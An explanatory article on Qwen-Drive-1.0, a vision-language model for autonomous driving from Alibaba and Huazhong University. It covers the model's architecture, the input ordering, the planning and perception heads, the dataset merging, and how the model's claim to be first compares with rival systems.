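# Qwen-Drive-1.0: Alibaba's open-source model for autonomous driving

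## The release and the background needed to follow it

Qwen-Drive-1.0 is an open-source neural network for autonomous driving. It uses camera images to answer written questions about a traffic scene, map the surroundings in three dimensions and plan the car's path for the next five seconds. Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes the company's general-purpose AI models, developed it with Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan.

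Xin Zhou, Zongchuang Zhao and fourteen colleagues describe the system in a technical report, *Qwen-Drive-1.0*, which appeared on 31 August 2026. Zhou and Zhao list both Alibaba and the university as affiliations. The project leaders, Zhibo Yang and Dayiheng Liu, belong to the Qwen team, and the corresponding authors, Dingkang Liang and Xiang Bai, belong to the university. The subtitle, "An Initial Step towards a Vision-Language Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving", is more modest than some of the publicity that followed.

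The weights, the trained numbers needed to run the network, came a few days after the report. In an undated exchange on the page for *Qwen-Drive-1.0* at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a reader pointed out that the download link led to an error and was told the files would be up the same day. Yang Liang (2026), in *阿里千问开源 Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B*, a Chinese news item of 7 September, wrote that Alibaba had open-sourced the model "this week". The item went up at 06:20 on a Monday, so the exact day of the release remains uncertain. TechNode, an English-language outlet on Chinese technology, also covered the release on 7 September and noted that it contains two versions of the planning component under an open licence.

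The "4B" in the full name, Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B, comes from the underlying general model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has roughly four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The team extended this model with two modules, a perception head for the 3D map and a Planning Expert for the path.

### Basic terms

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. A vision encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and the network processes these vectors together with the pieces of text in the question. The vectors and the pieces of text are both called tokens. The network produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the images, the question and the answer so far. Developers first train a VLM on internet-scale collections of images and text, which give it general knowledge. It can therefore recognise a school bus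 or a flooded road without special driving training.

To drive, a car needs a trajectory (a path with times attached) rather than text. Qwen-Drive-1.0 produces 50 waypoints at intervals of a tenth of a second. Each gives the distance ahead, the distance to the side and the direction the car should point. The distances are measured from the present position of the car under the model's control, which researchers call the ego vehicle. At 50 km/h, neighbouring waypoints are about 1.4 metres apart and the last is about 70 metres ahead.

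The 3D side of the system uses a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid seen from above with the ego vehicle at its centre. In a camera image, a small car nearby and a large truck far away can cover the same number of pixels. The grid gives each a position in metres and combines the views from six or eight cameras.

Qwen-Drive-1.0-SFT (for supervised fine-tuning) is the version of the planner trained only by imitation learning, and Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL is the same planner after reinforcement learning (RL). In imitation learning, the planner produces a trajectory for a recorded scene, and training adjusts the network to bring that trajectory closer to the path the human driver took. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out that a recording contains only one of several acceptable futures. If the human driver overtook a cyclist, training penalises a plan to wait behind, although waiting may have been just as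 safe. They add that the distance from the recorded path doesn't measure whether a plan ends in a collision. In reinforcement learning, the planner samples several trajectories for a scene, a scoring rule grades each one, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Tests of driving models differ in how much the model's output affects what happens next. An open-loop test feeds in moments from a recorded drive and compares each planned trajectory with the human driver's path, or with paths that human raters have graded. The test never moves the car along the planned trajectory, so a model that always steers ten centimetres too far left can score well because each new moment starts from the human driver's recorded position.

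NAVSIM, one of the benchmarks in the technical report, is a pseudo-closed-loop test. The software takes a single trajectory from the planner, moves a simulated car along it and checks for collisions and departures from the road. The planner cannot revise its trajectory, and all other road users repeat their recorded motion, so a driver behind will not brake if the simulated car stops suddenly. AlpaSim, a simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs a closed-loop test. The planner repeatedly produces a new trajectory, and each movement of the car changes the images it receives next. A drift of ten centimetres to the left can therefore grow until the model corrects it or the car leaves the lane.

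### From separate modules to vision-language-action models

Engineers long built driving software as a chain of separate modules that detected objects, predicted their movements, and planned and controlled the car. Such a chain is easy to interpret, as Xingcheng Zhou, Han and colleagues acknowledge in *OpenDriveVLA* (2026), but errors accumulate from one module to the next, and engineers tune each module to its own goal rather than to the quality of the final plan. UniAD, a 2023 system, kept a module for each task but trained them all together as one network, as Liu, Huang and colleagues recount in *DrivePI* (2025). Joint training improved planning a good deal but gave the network no knowledge beyond driving data, and a police officer waving traffic through a red light is hard to interpret from driving data alone.

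VLMs offered a source of that knowledge. *OccVLA* (2025) credits DriveVLM (2024) with first proposing to use one to plan a car's motion. DriveVLM is what *UniDriveVLA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls a dual system, in which a VLM supplies occasional trajectories or general instructions to guide a faster driving network. Later designs combine both jobs in a vision-language-action model, which produces a trajectory directly from images and text. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a well-known example, the model writes out the causes behind a driving decision and an attached decoder generates the trajectory.

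NVIDIA has since opened up a successor, Alpamayo 2. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* reports that, by NVIDIA's count, users had downloaded the Alpamayo models around 400,000 times since the family's launch in January. The same article gives a commercial reason for the open release, which is that NVIDIA sells the in-car hardware for which it tuned the smaller versions. Alibaba has a different reason, which starts from a complaint about how people usually train these models.

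### Why the team built it this way

Many teams turn a general VLM into a driving model through visual question answering (VQA). They show it traffic scenes with questions such as which vehicle the car should yield to, and train it on the written answers. The method is convenient because it turns every task into text, which a VLM already produces. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues find two faults in it.

One is that text does not specify geometry precisely. The training answer "a white van is parked ahead on the right" is correct whether the network places the van at eight metres or at fifteen, so nothing in the training pushes the network towards the right distance. Even if the network holds good spatial information, written answers give no direct way to check it. Other groups make a similar diagnosis. Xingcheng Zhou, Han and colleagues trace the weakness to the static, two-dimensional images on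 which VLMs learn, and Liu and colleagues argue that a network which only predicts the next token struggles to output a detailed 3D scene. Better geometry does not necessarily make for better driving, however. When the Qwen team trained versions with and without the 3D task, the difference in planning was small, and the team declines to attribute it to the 3D training.

The other fault is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow subject overwrites what the network learned before. This is a safety problem for driving, because no finite set of recordings contains every strange thing that can happen on a road, and the model has to rely on general knowledge for the rest. UniDriveVLA, which Li and colleagues built on Qwen3-VL, an earlier VLM from Alibaba, provides good evidence of the problem. They published scores for both models at eight billion parameters. On RealWorldQA, a test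 with questions about everyday photographs, Qwen3-VL scores 69.0 and UniDriveVLA 49.9. On MMStar, a broader test of visual reasoning, the score falls from 63.0 to 43.3. The scores fell even though 70% of the data in the first stage of UniDriveVLA's training was general material.

Li and colleagues argue that 3D perception and language interfere with each other when the same weights have to learn both. To test this, they trained one version of their model with shared weights and another with separate weights for each task. In the shared version, the internal vectors for language and perception became almost identical in the deeper layers. Separate weights raised the average score on general questions from 31.1 to 45.5 and cut the mean error of the planned path from 0.64 to 0.53 metres, but perception scores barely changed (0.437 against 0.439 for object detection, and no change for mapping).

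The Qwen team instead used a joint training stage in which the same VLM weights learn from both the 3D task and written answers, and mixed a large share of general images and questions into the data to protect against forgetting. By the team's own measurements, Qwen-Drive-1.0 lost very little of its general ability, far less than we would expect if sharing weights were harmful in itself, as Li and colleagues argue. This suggests that the harm depends on how the weights are shared and what else is in the training data.

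From the two faults Zhou, Zhao and colleagues derive three requirements for a practical driving model:

- The architecture of the pretrained VLM should stay as it is, so that the model remains easy to use.
- An explicit perception module should expose the 3D information in the network and allow people to measure it.
- The model should learn about driving while it keeps most of its general abilities.

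"Architecture" here means the arrangement of layers and connections. Training changes the weights, so the VLM in Qwen-Drive-1.0 has the same architecture as the Qwen3.5-4B that Alibaba had published earlier, but different weights.

The third requirement also has a commercial side. Cars have tended to carry one computer for the cockpit (the screen, the voice assistant) and another for driving. According to Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, manufacturers are now moving both onto a single computing platform, which costs less but leaves less computing power for each function. A model that can both talk with a passenger and plan the car's path would suit such a platform. A driving model that has lost the ability to converse would need a second model beside it, which would cancel the saving. This is a sound argument for preserving general skills, but it is less complete as an argument about cost. One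 set of weights uses less memory than two, but answering a passenger and planning the next trajectory still need the same processor, possibly at the same moment.

Qwen-Drive-1.0 also fits a wider effort at Alibaba to put its models into machines. Qwen-VLA, a vision-language-action model for several kinds of robot, appeared in May 2026, and Qiuyue Wang and Mingsheng Li contributed to both models. In June, Alibaba launched the Qwen-Robot series. Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models* (2026) describes it as the first complete family of robot models in the Qwen line and mentions in-car robots among its uses. Qwen-Drive-1.0 starts from the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B rather than from Qwen-VLA or the Qwen-Robot series.

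### The claim to be first

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues present Qwen-Drive-1.0 as "to our knowledge" the first vision-language foundation model for autonomous driving to unify 3D perception, visual question answering and motion planning within a single pretrained vision-language model (VLM). A foundation model is a general model that others adapt to their own purposes. In their list of contributions, they narrow the claim to models that do this without changing the VLM's architecture.

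The model card, the description that accompanies the weights, omits "to our knowledge". The Hugging Face copy, *Qwen Drive 1.0 4B*, calls the model the first to unify perception and question answering "at the pretraining stage" and then extend to planning. The team's announcement uses the same sentence. The phrase makes sense only if "pretraining" means the project's own joint training stage, before the planner is added, because Alibaba had already pretrained Qwen3.5-4B before the driving work could build on it. In the body of the Chinese news item, Yang Liang includes the conditions and attributes the statement to Alibaba, but the headline omits the conditions and calls the model the first vision-language foundation model for autonomous driving.

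The claim does not hold without its conditions. UniDriveVLA, dated 3 April 2026, combined the same three tasks almost five months earlier. It answers questions, detects objects in 3D, maps the road, predicts occupied space and plans a trajectory. The Qwen team knew of it, since they test their own model against it. DrivePI, from December 2025, has output heads for text, 3D occupancy, motion and planning, and Liu and colleagues call it the first unified framework of its kind. Xiang Bai is an author of both DrivePI and Qwen-Drive-1.0, yet the later report does not cite the earlier one. OpenDriveVLA also combines 3D detection and mapping with question answering and planning. In a looser sense the idea is older still, since *RoboTron-Drive* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had already offered an "all-in-one" model for perception, prediction and planning.

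The conditions exclude these systems, some more clearly than others. DrivePI needs lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and it feeds a bird's-eye-view representation into a small language model rather than starting from a complete VLM. OpenDriveVLA also puts a 3D perception module in front of its language model. UniDriveVLA is a much closer case because it does start from a pretrained VLM. It adds two sets of weights, one for perception and one for action, that run beside the VLM through every layer. A shared attention step, in which tokens draw on information from one another, connects all three. A mask makes the connection one-way, so perception tokens can draw on the language side and action tokens on both, but language tokens receive nothing from the other two. The language path in UniDriveVLA therefore also works much as it did in the original VLM. The Planning Expert in Qwen-Drive-1.0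 has a similar one-way connection.

The narrow claim therefore holds, at least against these rivals, though it rests mostly on how the model is packaged. The packaging is of some use, since a developer can load the VLM in Qwen-Drive-1.0 on its own, as an ordinary question-answering model, and attach the perception head or the planner only when needed. But it leaves the three tasks less unified than in UniDriveVLA, whose planner draws directly on the perception tokens. The Planning Expert in Qwen-Drive-1.0 never receives the 3D objects or the road map that the perception head produces, so the design does not force the planned path to agree with that map. The planner has only whatever spatial knowledge the joint training left in the shared VLM.

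## How images, motion history and questions enter the shared model

How the shared VLM was built limits what the planner can use. Alibaba launched the Qwen3.5 series in February 2026 with a 397-billion-parameter model, and Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 4B (Non-reasoning)* dates the 4B model to 2 March. Alibaba Cloud's February announcement, *Qwen3.5*, describes "early text-vision fusion", meaning that the developers trained the network on images and text together from an early stage. Developers built many older VLMs by attaching a vision encoder to a finished language model.

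The vision encoder in Qwen3.5-4B follows SigLIP, a method that trains an image encoder on pairs of pictures and captions. AlphaNeural's *Model Card for Qwen3.5-4B (4-bit GGUF, with vision)*, which describes a compressed copy of the model, lists 24 layers for the encoder and a "2x2 spatial merge". The merge turns four neighbouring image patches into one token. Each token then enters the language model as a vector of 2,560 numbers, the same length as a text token's vector.

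### Two kinds of attention

The language model in Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, arranged in eight groups of four, according to Qwen's model card. In each group, the first three layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of gated linear attention, and the last uses softmax attention, the standard mechanism in most language models.

A softmax attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. To update a token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one (the softmax step) and uses those weights to sum the values. If a question is about a van, the queries from its tokens can match the keys of the image patches that show the van, and the values from those patches then dominate the sum. The layer has to store a key and a value for every token. In Qwen3.5-4B, each softmax layer has 16 sets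 of queries that share four sets of keys and values. Each vector contains 256 numbers, so the layer stores 2,048 numbers per token.

Each Gated DeltaNet layer instead keeps a memory of fixed size, a set of matrices, and updates it with every new token. A gate first scales down the old content by a learned amount. The layer then looks up the new token's key in the memory and adjusts the memory so that the result is closer to the token's value. By the dimensions in Qwen's model card, one layer's memory holds about 524,000 numbers, as many as a softmax layer stores for 256 tokens. Because this size is fixed, long inputs take less computation and storage than in a softmax layer.

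Trilogy AI's *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models* describes the fixed memory behind this saving as a compressed record that loses fine detail, so a purely linear model becomes worse at finding one exact fact in a long input. The softmax layers at regular intervals preserve that ability.

The Planning Expert connects to only the eight softmax layers of the VLM's 32 because it also uses ordinary attention. It compares queries from its own trajectory tokens with keys from the VLM and draws on the matching values, so it needs a separate key and value for each image token and each word. Only the softmax layers store these. The other 24 layers are linear and blend the tokens into fixed-size memories. Their output still reaches the planner indirectly, because each softmax layer computes its keys and values from the output of the three linear layers before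 it.

### Labelling the cameras and the moments

The language model receives the images as one long sequence of tokens, and the image tokens contain nothing that identifies which camera or moment they came from. Without this information, the model could misread a driving scene, because an object at the left edge of an image is on the car's left if the front camera took it but on the car's right if the rear camera did.

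Zhou, Zhao and colleagues therefore add short text labels to the images. Eight view tags name the directions around the car: front, front right, right, back right, back, back left, left and front left. A frame tag, the word "frame" followed by a number, identifies the moment. They omit the view tag when an input has only one camera, and the frame tag when it has only one moment.

Both kinds of tag use ordinary tokens already in the model's vocabulary. Words such as "back" and "left" have meanings from pretraining, and attention can link an image's tokens to the words just before them. Developers often add special tokens for such purposes, but a new token's vector has no meaning until training gives it one. Using existing tokens also keeps the vocabulary the same size, which fits the team's rule that the VLM's architecture should not change.

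One of the team's published test cases suggests that the trained network processes the tags as words rather than as rigid codes. The test question is about the distance between two parked cars in different camera views. Its prompt labels the cameras in plain prose, but the model's answer uses the capitalised form of the training tags for the front and back-right views.

But the tags give only a rough direction, because the front-left cameras of two cars may point at different angles and have different lenses. Engineers record where each camera sits, which way it points and how its lens maps directions onto pixels as calibration data. The perception head receives this data, but the planner's inputs don't include it, so the network has to infer the geometry from the images.

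### Two orders for the same images

When an input contains images from several cameras and several moments, their order depends on the task. For question answering, the images are grouped by moment, with all camera views from the first moment followed by all views from the second, and so on. For planning, they are grouped by camera, starting with every moment from the front camera, then every moment from the next.

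The planning order places successive images from the same camera next to each other. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes changes over time visible within each view, which matters for control when the surroundings are moving. They cite research on robotic manipulation in support. If a cyclist ahead drifts towards the lane, for example, four adjacent images show the movement, with no images from other cameras between them.

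The team gives no reason for the order it uses in question answering. A plausible one is that many driving questions concern a single moment across several cameras, such as whether anything blocks a left turn. The order also matters less in question answering, because only 4.4% of the 3.09 million public driving examples that the team kept after filtering combine several views with several moments. For the 61.6% that show several views at one moment, the two orders are identical.

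The order of the images also matters because Qwen3.5-4B is a causal model, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. In the planning order, the current front image comes after three older front images and before all the side images, so its tokens can contain information about movement ahead but none from the side cameras. In the question-answering order, the current images come last, and each can draw on every older image from every camera. The missing side information need not harm the planner, which has access to the keys and values of all the images and can combine the cameras itself. The team did not publish a comparison of the two orders, so the benefit of the planning order has been argued but not measured.

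### What each task receives

The tasks also differ in how many images they use, at what size and with what other information:

| Task | Images | Other input |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | One or several views, at one or several moments, or a video | The written question |
| 3D perception | Six or eight views around the car, current moment only, at 896 × 512 pixels | Calibration of every camera |
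| Planning | Front, front-left and front-right views at four moments, half a second apart | Past path, navigation command, current motion of the car and, optionally, a written reason |

The planning images cover the present and the previous 1.5 seconds. The team resizes current images to a height of 720 pixels and older ones to 320, so an older image has about a fifth as many pixels as a current one. If the number of tokens rises in proportion to the pixels, the three current and nine older images together use about 40% of the tokens that twelve 720p images would.

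These reductions matter because camera images use many tokens. *HERMES* (Xin Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier driving model, estimates that a set of unreduced views at 1600 × 900 pixels takes about 47,000 tokens. That would fit within Qwen3.5-4B's limit of 262,144 tokens, but a car would have to process all of them before acting on the scene. The team's compromise keeps more detail in the current images, where it is most useful because a distant traffic light has to be legible. Older images mainly show how things have moved. The half-second spacing is more doubtful, and the team suspects that it slows the planner's reactions in closed-loop driving.

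The planner receives no input from behind the car, so it cannot detect a vehicle approaching quickly in the next lane until one of the three forward cameras captures it. This is a serious limitation for lane changes, and the perception head's all-round view cannot compensate for it.

Motion history reaches the planner by two routes. The prompt lists the car's recent positions as text, which the VLM processes with the images, and the Planning Expert also receives an encoding of the same positions directly. The navigation command takes both routes too, while the car's current motion goes only to the Planning Expert.

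Questions can also include numbers. In one of the team's examples, the prompt contains a camera's focal length and image centre in plain text, along with a request for a 3D box around each car. The model outputs three boxes, centred about 8.6, 16.8 and 22.0 metres in front of the camera. The VLM writes these coordinates as text, without using the perception head.

### A trajectory written as text

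The VLM can write a path in the same way, and the appendix to *Qwen-Drive-1.0* contains a complete example. The prompt includes a note that the images are grouped by camera, with four moments for each, and a list of four positions of the car. The positions are relative to where the car is now, so the past ones are negative: -15.65 metres at 1.5 seconds ago, then -10.38, -5.16 and 0. The car has covered roughly 5.2 metres every half second, or about 37 km/h. The navigation command is to go straight, and the requested output is one sentence of reasoning and eight waypoints at half-second intervals, covering the next four seconds.

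The model outputs the sentence "Follow the lead vehicle through the intersection under the green traffic light," followed by the eight waypoints. The first is 5.09 metres ahead, the second 10.12 and the last 39.24. None is more than four centimetres to the side, and every heading is zero. According to the team, the path closely follows the one the human driver took.

The answer is sensible, but its path is weak evidence that the model uses the camera images. The car was already slowing slightly, as its last three steps were 5.27, 5.22 and 5.16 metres. If each later step shrinks by the same average amount, the car ends up 39.20 metres ahead after four seconds, four centimetres from the model's answer. Nearly the same path can therefore be calculated from the four past positions alone, and only the sentence about the lead vehicle and the green light requires the images.

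In the text route, the language model writes 24 numbers as text, token by token, as it writes any other answer. The separate Planning Expert generates all its waypoints together, directly as numerical values.

*VLMPlanner* (2025) attributes inaccurate trajectories partly to this use of text, which worsens language models' weakness in arithmetic and geometric reasoning. The training objective is part of the problem because it scores each token without measuring how far the predicted position is from the correct one. If the correct position is 39.24 metres, 19.24 and 39.25 each have one wrong digit, but the first is off by 20 metres and the second by a centimetre.

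Some developers still generate waypoints with the language model. *DriveMA-2B*, by the user zwc2003, describes a driving model built on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B that works in two turns. The model first predicts a compact description of the manoeuvre from the images and the vehicle's state, then generates waypoints to match. The Qwen team also included written trajectories in its training data, but it built the Planning Expert to produce the planning results it reports.

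### Four modes of use

The model card on Hugging Face describes four ways to run the system. Question answering needs only the VLM, and the written trajectory above belongs to this mode.

In direct planning, the VLM processes the images and prompt once and generates no text. The Planning Expert then generates a trajectory from the stored keys and values. In reasoning planning, the VLM first generates a short reason for the manoeuvre, and the keys and values for that text are added to the stored ones before the Planning Expert starts. This takes longer because each token of the reason requires another pass through all 32 layers. The sample code requests six candidate trajectories and receives them with the written reason.

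The planner's SFT version supports both planning modes. The developers advise using the RL version only with reasoning, because during reinforcement learning they scored only trajectories that the planner generated with a written reason.

Perception mode attaches the perception head to the same VLM and returns 3D objects, occupied space and a road map. Perception and planning use different views at different image sizes, so a developer who wants the map and a trajectory at the same moment has to put two sets of images through the VLM. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the mismatch in formats, time spans and resolutions limits how much learning one task helps with another, and they list closer alignment as future work.

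## How the perception head builds a 3D picture of the surroundings

The perception head turns one set of simultaneous images from six or eight cameras into a 3D description of the scene. The model card on Hugging Face lists 0.5 GB of weights for it (about 250 million parameters at two bytes each), compared with 9.1 GB for the VLM. The developers kept the head simple because they also want to use it as a probe.

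A probe is a small network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger, frozen network. The more accurately the probe predicts a property, the more the vectors encode about that property, as *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) explains. Here the properties are the position and type of everything around the car.

### Features from before and after the language model

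For each camera, the head takes two sets of feature vectors. The first, $F^v$, comes straight from the vision encoder and mainly describes local appearance, such as edges and textures. The second, $F^m$, consists of the same image tokens after they have passed through the whole language model, where each token takes in information from the tokens before it and so contains more about the scene as a whole.

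Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use the encoder features to build the geometry and the language-model features to add meaning. However, geometry may not be easier to find before the language model. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA, a small probe recovered more depth information after the language model than after the vision encoder. The Qwen team published no version of its head that uses only one of the two feature sets, so how much each contributes is unknown.

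### Lifting the images into space

A pixel shows the direction of an object but not its distance. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) introduced a way to consider many possible distances instead of choosing one. For each pixel, a network predicts the probability of each distance in a fixed set. The method then places a copy of the pixel's feature at every distance, multiplied by the probability of that distance.

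The perception head applies the same idea. Its depth network divides the range of distances into bins and assigns each pixel a set of probabilities that add up to one. The head also divides the space around the car into small boxes called voxels. For the centre $p$ of a voxel, the calibration data of camera $i$ give the position $(u_i, v_i)$ at which that point appears in the image, and the depth bin $d_i$ into which its distance falls. The voxel's feature is then

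$$V(p) = \sum_{i \in \Omega(p)} D_i(u_i, v_i, d_i)\, F_i^v(u_i, v_i)$$

where $\Omega(p)$ is the set of cameras whose images include the point, $D_i$ is the depth probability and $F_i^v$ is the encoder feature at that pixel.

Suppose $p$ lies on the side of a parked van, where the front and front-left images overlap. Real features contain many numbers, but two are enough for an example. At the pixel where $p$ appears, the front camera has the feature (4, 1), and the depth network gives a probability of 0.6 to the distance of $p$. The front-left camera has the feature (2, 3) and a probability of 0.3. The voxel receives

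$$0.6 \times (4, 1) + 0.3 \times (2, 3) = (3.0,\ 1.5)$$

A point two metres further along the same ray from the front camera lies inside the van. It projects to the same pixel and so gets the same feature, but the probability for this distance is only 0.05. If the front-left camera adds nothing here, the voxel receives (0.2, 0.05), which is close to empty. The van's features therefore collect at its visible surface. When the depth network gives similar probabilities to many distances, it spreads a feature thinly along the whole ray. A second camera then helps because its rays cross the first camera's at an angle, and the two contributions add up only where the rays meet.

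The depth network is never given correct distances during training. It learns only from errors in the boxes and maps, which occur when a wrong distance puts features in the wrong voxels. Many recording cars carry lidar, which can be used to teach depth more directly. In *From Foundation VLM to Versatile Driving VLM*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) projected lidar points onto the images, let a depth model fill the gaps and trained a different VLM to reproduce the result. They then froze the vision encoder and trained a new detection head on it. The head scored 34.7 for detection on the nuScenes dataset when the encoder had only ordinary training on driving questions, and 38.2 when the depth task was added. Wu and colleagues conclude that metric depth is the main thing general VLMs lack for driving, and their comparison supports the Qwen team's complaint that written answers teach little geometry.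 It also suggests that depth targets might improve the Qwen head, though the team did not report trying them.

### Combining the cameras on one grid

The lifting step produces a 3D volume, which the head flattens along its height into a bird's-eye-view grid. Each cell of this grid becomes the starting value of a query in a transformer, a network built from attention layers.

Each layer of this transformer has two steps. In self-attention, the grid cells exchange information, so a kerb visible in two places can help fill the gap between them. In deformable cross-attention, each cell collects information from the language-model features $F^m$ at a few learned positions instead of every position in every image, which saves much computation. Because $F^m$ has only one coarse resolution, a small network first converts it to several resolutions.

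The starting values give the transformer a rough layout of the scene, which it would otherwise have to build from the language-model features alone. The finished grid, $B$, combines the geometry of the lifted volume with the context from the language model, and all three outputs use it.

### Three outputs and one loss

The object decoder starts with a set of candidate objects and refines each one over several layers using the grid. It outputs a list of 3D boxes, each with a class such as pedestrian or vehicle.

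The occupancy output assigns every voxel a class, which can be "empty". This is useful for objects that don't fit well in a box, such as a fallen branch. The grid $B$ is flat, so it cannot distinguish a bridge overhead from a wall across the road. The head therefore expands $B$ along the vertical axis and merges it with the lifted volume, which still has height information. A small 3D network then labels the voxels.

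Another small network makes the road map by labelling each cell of the flat grid, for example as a crosswalk or a road edge. The map covers 30 metres ahead and behind and 15 metres to each side, in cells of 15 centimetres. At 50 km/h the car travels 30 metres in about two seconds, so its five-second trajectory extends well beyond the map.

Training minimises the sum of three losses, one for each output:

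$$L_{perc} = L_{det} + L_{occ} + L_{map}$$

For detection, an algorithm first pairs predicted boxes with labelled ones, one to one, at the lowest total cost. The loss then has two terms at each decoder layer $l$:

$$L_{det} = \sum_{l} \left( 2\,L_{focal}^{(l)} + 0.75\,L_{\ell_1}^{(l)} \right)$$

The focal term penalises wrong class predictions and gives less weight to easy cases, which would otherwise dominate because most candidates match no object. The $\ell_1$ term sums the absolute errors in the numbers that describe the box. Since every layer has its own loss, the early layers also learn to produce usable boxes.

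The other two losses are

$$L_{occ} = 100\,L_{focal} + L_{geo} + L_{sem} + L_{lov}, \qquad L_{map} = 100\,L_{focal} + L_{lov}$$

$L_{geo}$ compares occupied and empty space over the whole scene, and $L_{sem}$ does the same for each class. $L_{lov}$ is a smooth substitute for intersection over union (IoU), the measure the tests use. IoU divides the volume or area that the prediction and label share by the total they cover together, so a perfect match scores 100% and no overlap scores zero.

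### Merging two sets of labels

The head learns from two public datasets. nuScenes supplies 28,000 annotated moments for training and 6,000 for validation, recorded with six cameras. OpenScene has eight cameras and is far larger, with 607,000 training moments. For validation, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues held back 16 recorded drives with 9,000 moments. The two datasets use different classes, so the team reduced both to the finest division that they share:

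| Output | Number of classes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7 | Vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, traffic cone, barrier, construction-zone sign, generic object |
| Occupancy | 10 | The seven object classes, driveable surface, background, empty |
| Road map | 6 | Driveable surface, road line, road edge, crosswalk, walkway, background |

For nuScenes, the team merged cars, trucks, trailers, buses and construction vehicles into one vehicle class, and motorcycles into the bicycle class. Debris, bicycle racks and animals became generic objects. Only OpenScene labels construction-zone signs, so the team calculates the loss for that class only on OpenScene samples. After the merging, the head can no longer tell a bus from a car, which is a drawback for driving because the two behave differently at a bus stop.

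OpenScene and nuScenes each lacked an occupancy class, which the team filled in from other annotations. OpenScene did not separate driveable ground from other background, so the team overlaid the road map from nuPlan, the source of OpenScene's recordings, on the voxels and relabelled ground voxels inside driveable regions. nuScenes had no occupancy labels for generic objects, so the team relabelled voxels that already had a label and lay inside the 3D boxes of items such as debris. The road maps needed no such repair because both datasets store them as lines and shapes, which the team converts to the same six classes during training.

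The voxel grids were harder to reconcile. Both contain 200 × 200 × 16 voxels, but nuScenes uses 0.4-metre voxels and extends 40 metres from the centre in each horizontal direction, while OpenScene uses 0.5-metre voxels and extends 50 metres. The voxel with horizontal index 150 is therefore centred 20.2 metres from the middle of the nuScenes grid but 25.25 metres from the middle of the OpenScene grid. Vertically, the nuScenes grid runs from 1 metre below its origin to 5.4 metres above it, and the OpenScene grid from 4 metres below to 4 metres above. If the head treated matching indices as the same place, it would learn positions that are off by several metres.

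Converting one dataset's labels to the other's grid would resolve the mismatch but introduce errors. Labels are categories, and "pedestrian" and "empty" have no meaningful average, so the conversion would have to pick one category for each new voxel. This would shift the edges of objects and could delete a thin pole.

The team leaves each dataset's labels on their original grid and resamples the predicted features to match, since features are lists of numbers and can be averaged. For each target voxel, the head takes a weighted average of the eight nearest points in its lifted volume, which is called trilinear sampling. Training can pass error signals back through this average, and one occupancy network can work with both grids.

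### What the tests measured

The team first trained only the new perception head, keeping the vision encoder and the language model frozen. It then trained all three together, with written questions mixed into the training data. Comparing the results after each stage shows how much the shared model had to change.

The main detection measure is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted object counts as correct if its centre, seen from above, lies within a set distance of the labelled centre. Average precision is high when a model finds most of the objects with few false alarms, and mAP averages it over all classes and over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For occupancy and maps, the measure is IoU averaged over the classes (mIoU).

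For comparison, the team rebuilt three established camera-based detectors, PETR, PETRv2 and BEVFormerV2, and trained them on the merged nuScenes labels for 24 passes through the data. It also extended BEVFormerV2 to perform all three tasks. The team trained one version of each detector with ResNet-50, an older and much smaller image network, and another starting from Qwen3.5-4B's vision encoder.

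| Model | Training data | nuScenes: objects (mAP) | nuScenes: map (mIoU) | nuScenes: occupancy (mIoU) | OpenScene: objects (mAP) | OpenScene: map (mIoU) | OpenScene: occupancy (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-task BEVFormerV2, ResNet-50 | nuScenes | 35.34 | 48.49 | 23.39 | – | – | – |
| Three-task BEVFormerV2, Qwen encoder | nuScenes | 41.94 | 47.76 | 25.72 | – | – | – |
| PETRv2, Qwen encoder | nuScenes | 36.10 | 57.62 | – | – | – | – |
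| Qwen head, shared model frozen | nuScenes | 35.60 | 55.55 | 20.21 | 16.14 | 40.45 | 11.50 |
| Qwen head, shared model frozen | Both | 33.49 | 51.15 | 14.83 | 40.57 | 66.34 | 20.13 |
| Qwen head and shared model trained together | Both | 43.95 | 60.99 | 19.82 | 43.45 | 71.27 | 19.84 |

On nuScenes, the fully trained system has the best detection score, two points above the three-task BEVFormerV2, and the best road map score, more than three points above PETRv2, but it is clearly behind in occupancy. Replacing ResNet-50 with the Qwen encoder also raised the detection scores of the established detectors by 6.6 to 10.1 points. Some of that gain may come from the encoder's larger size rather than its pretraining.

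### What the frozen features contain

With the shared model frozen, the head trained on nuScenes reached 35.60 mAP, 6.34 points below the three-task BEVFormerV2 with the Qwen encoder. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images and text produces features that do not "directly expose" the 3D structure driving requires. When training also updated the encoder and the language model, the score of the head trained on both datasets rose by 10.46 points. The team adds that this head had already stopped improving with the model frozen, so training the head alone for longer would not have produced this gain.

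A model's features can contain information that is hard to extract directly. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL with a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums. The probe's error in predicting depth was 0.074 at the first layer of the language model and 0.907 at the thirty-fifth. A non-linear probe at the thirty-fifth layer had an error of 0.074, so the depth information was still present but in a different form. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) likewise argues that frozen features already encode geometry and that light fine-tuning is enough to recover it.

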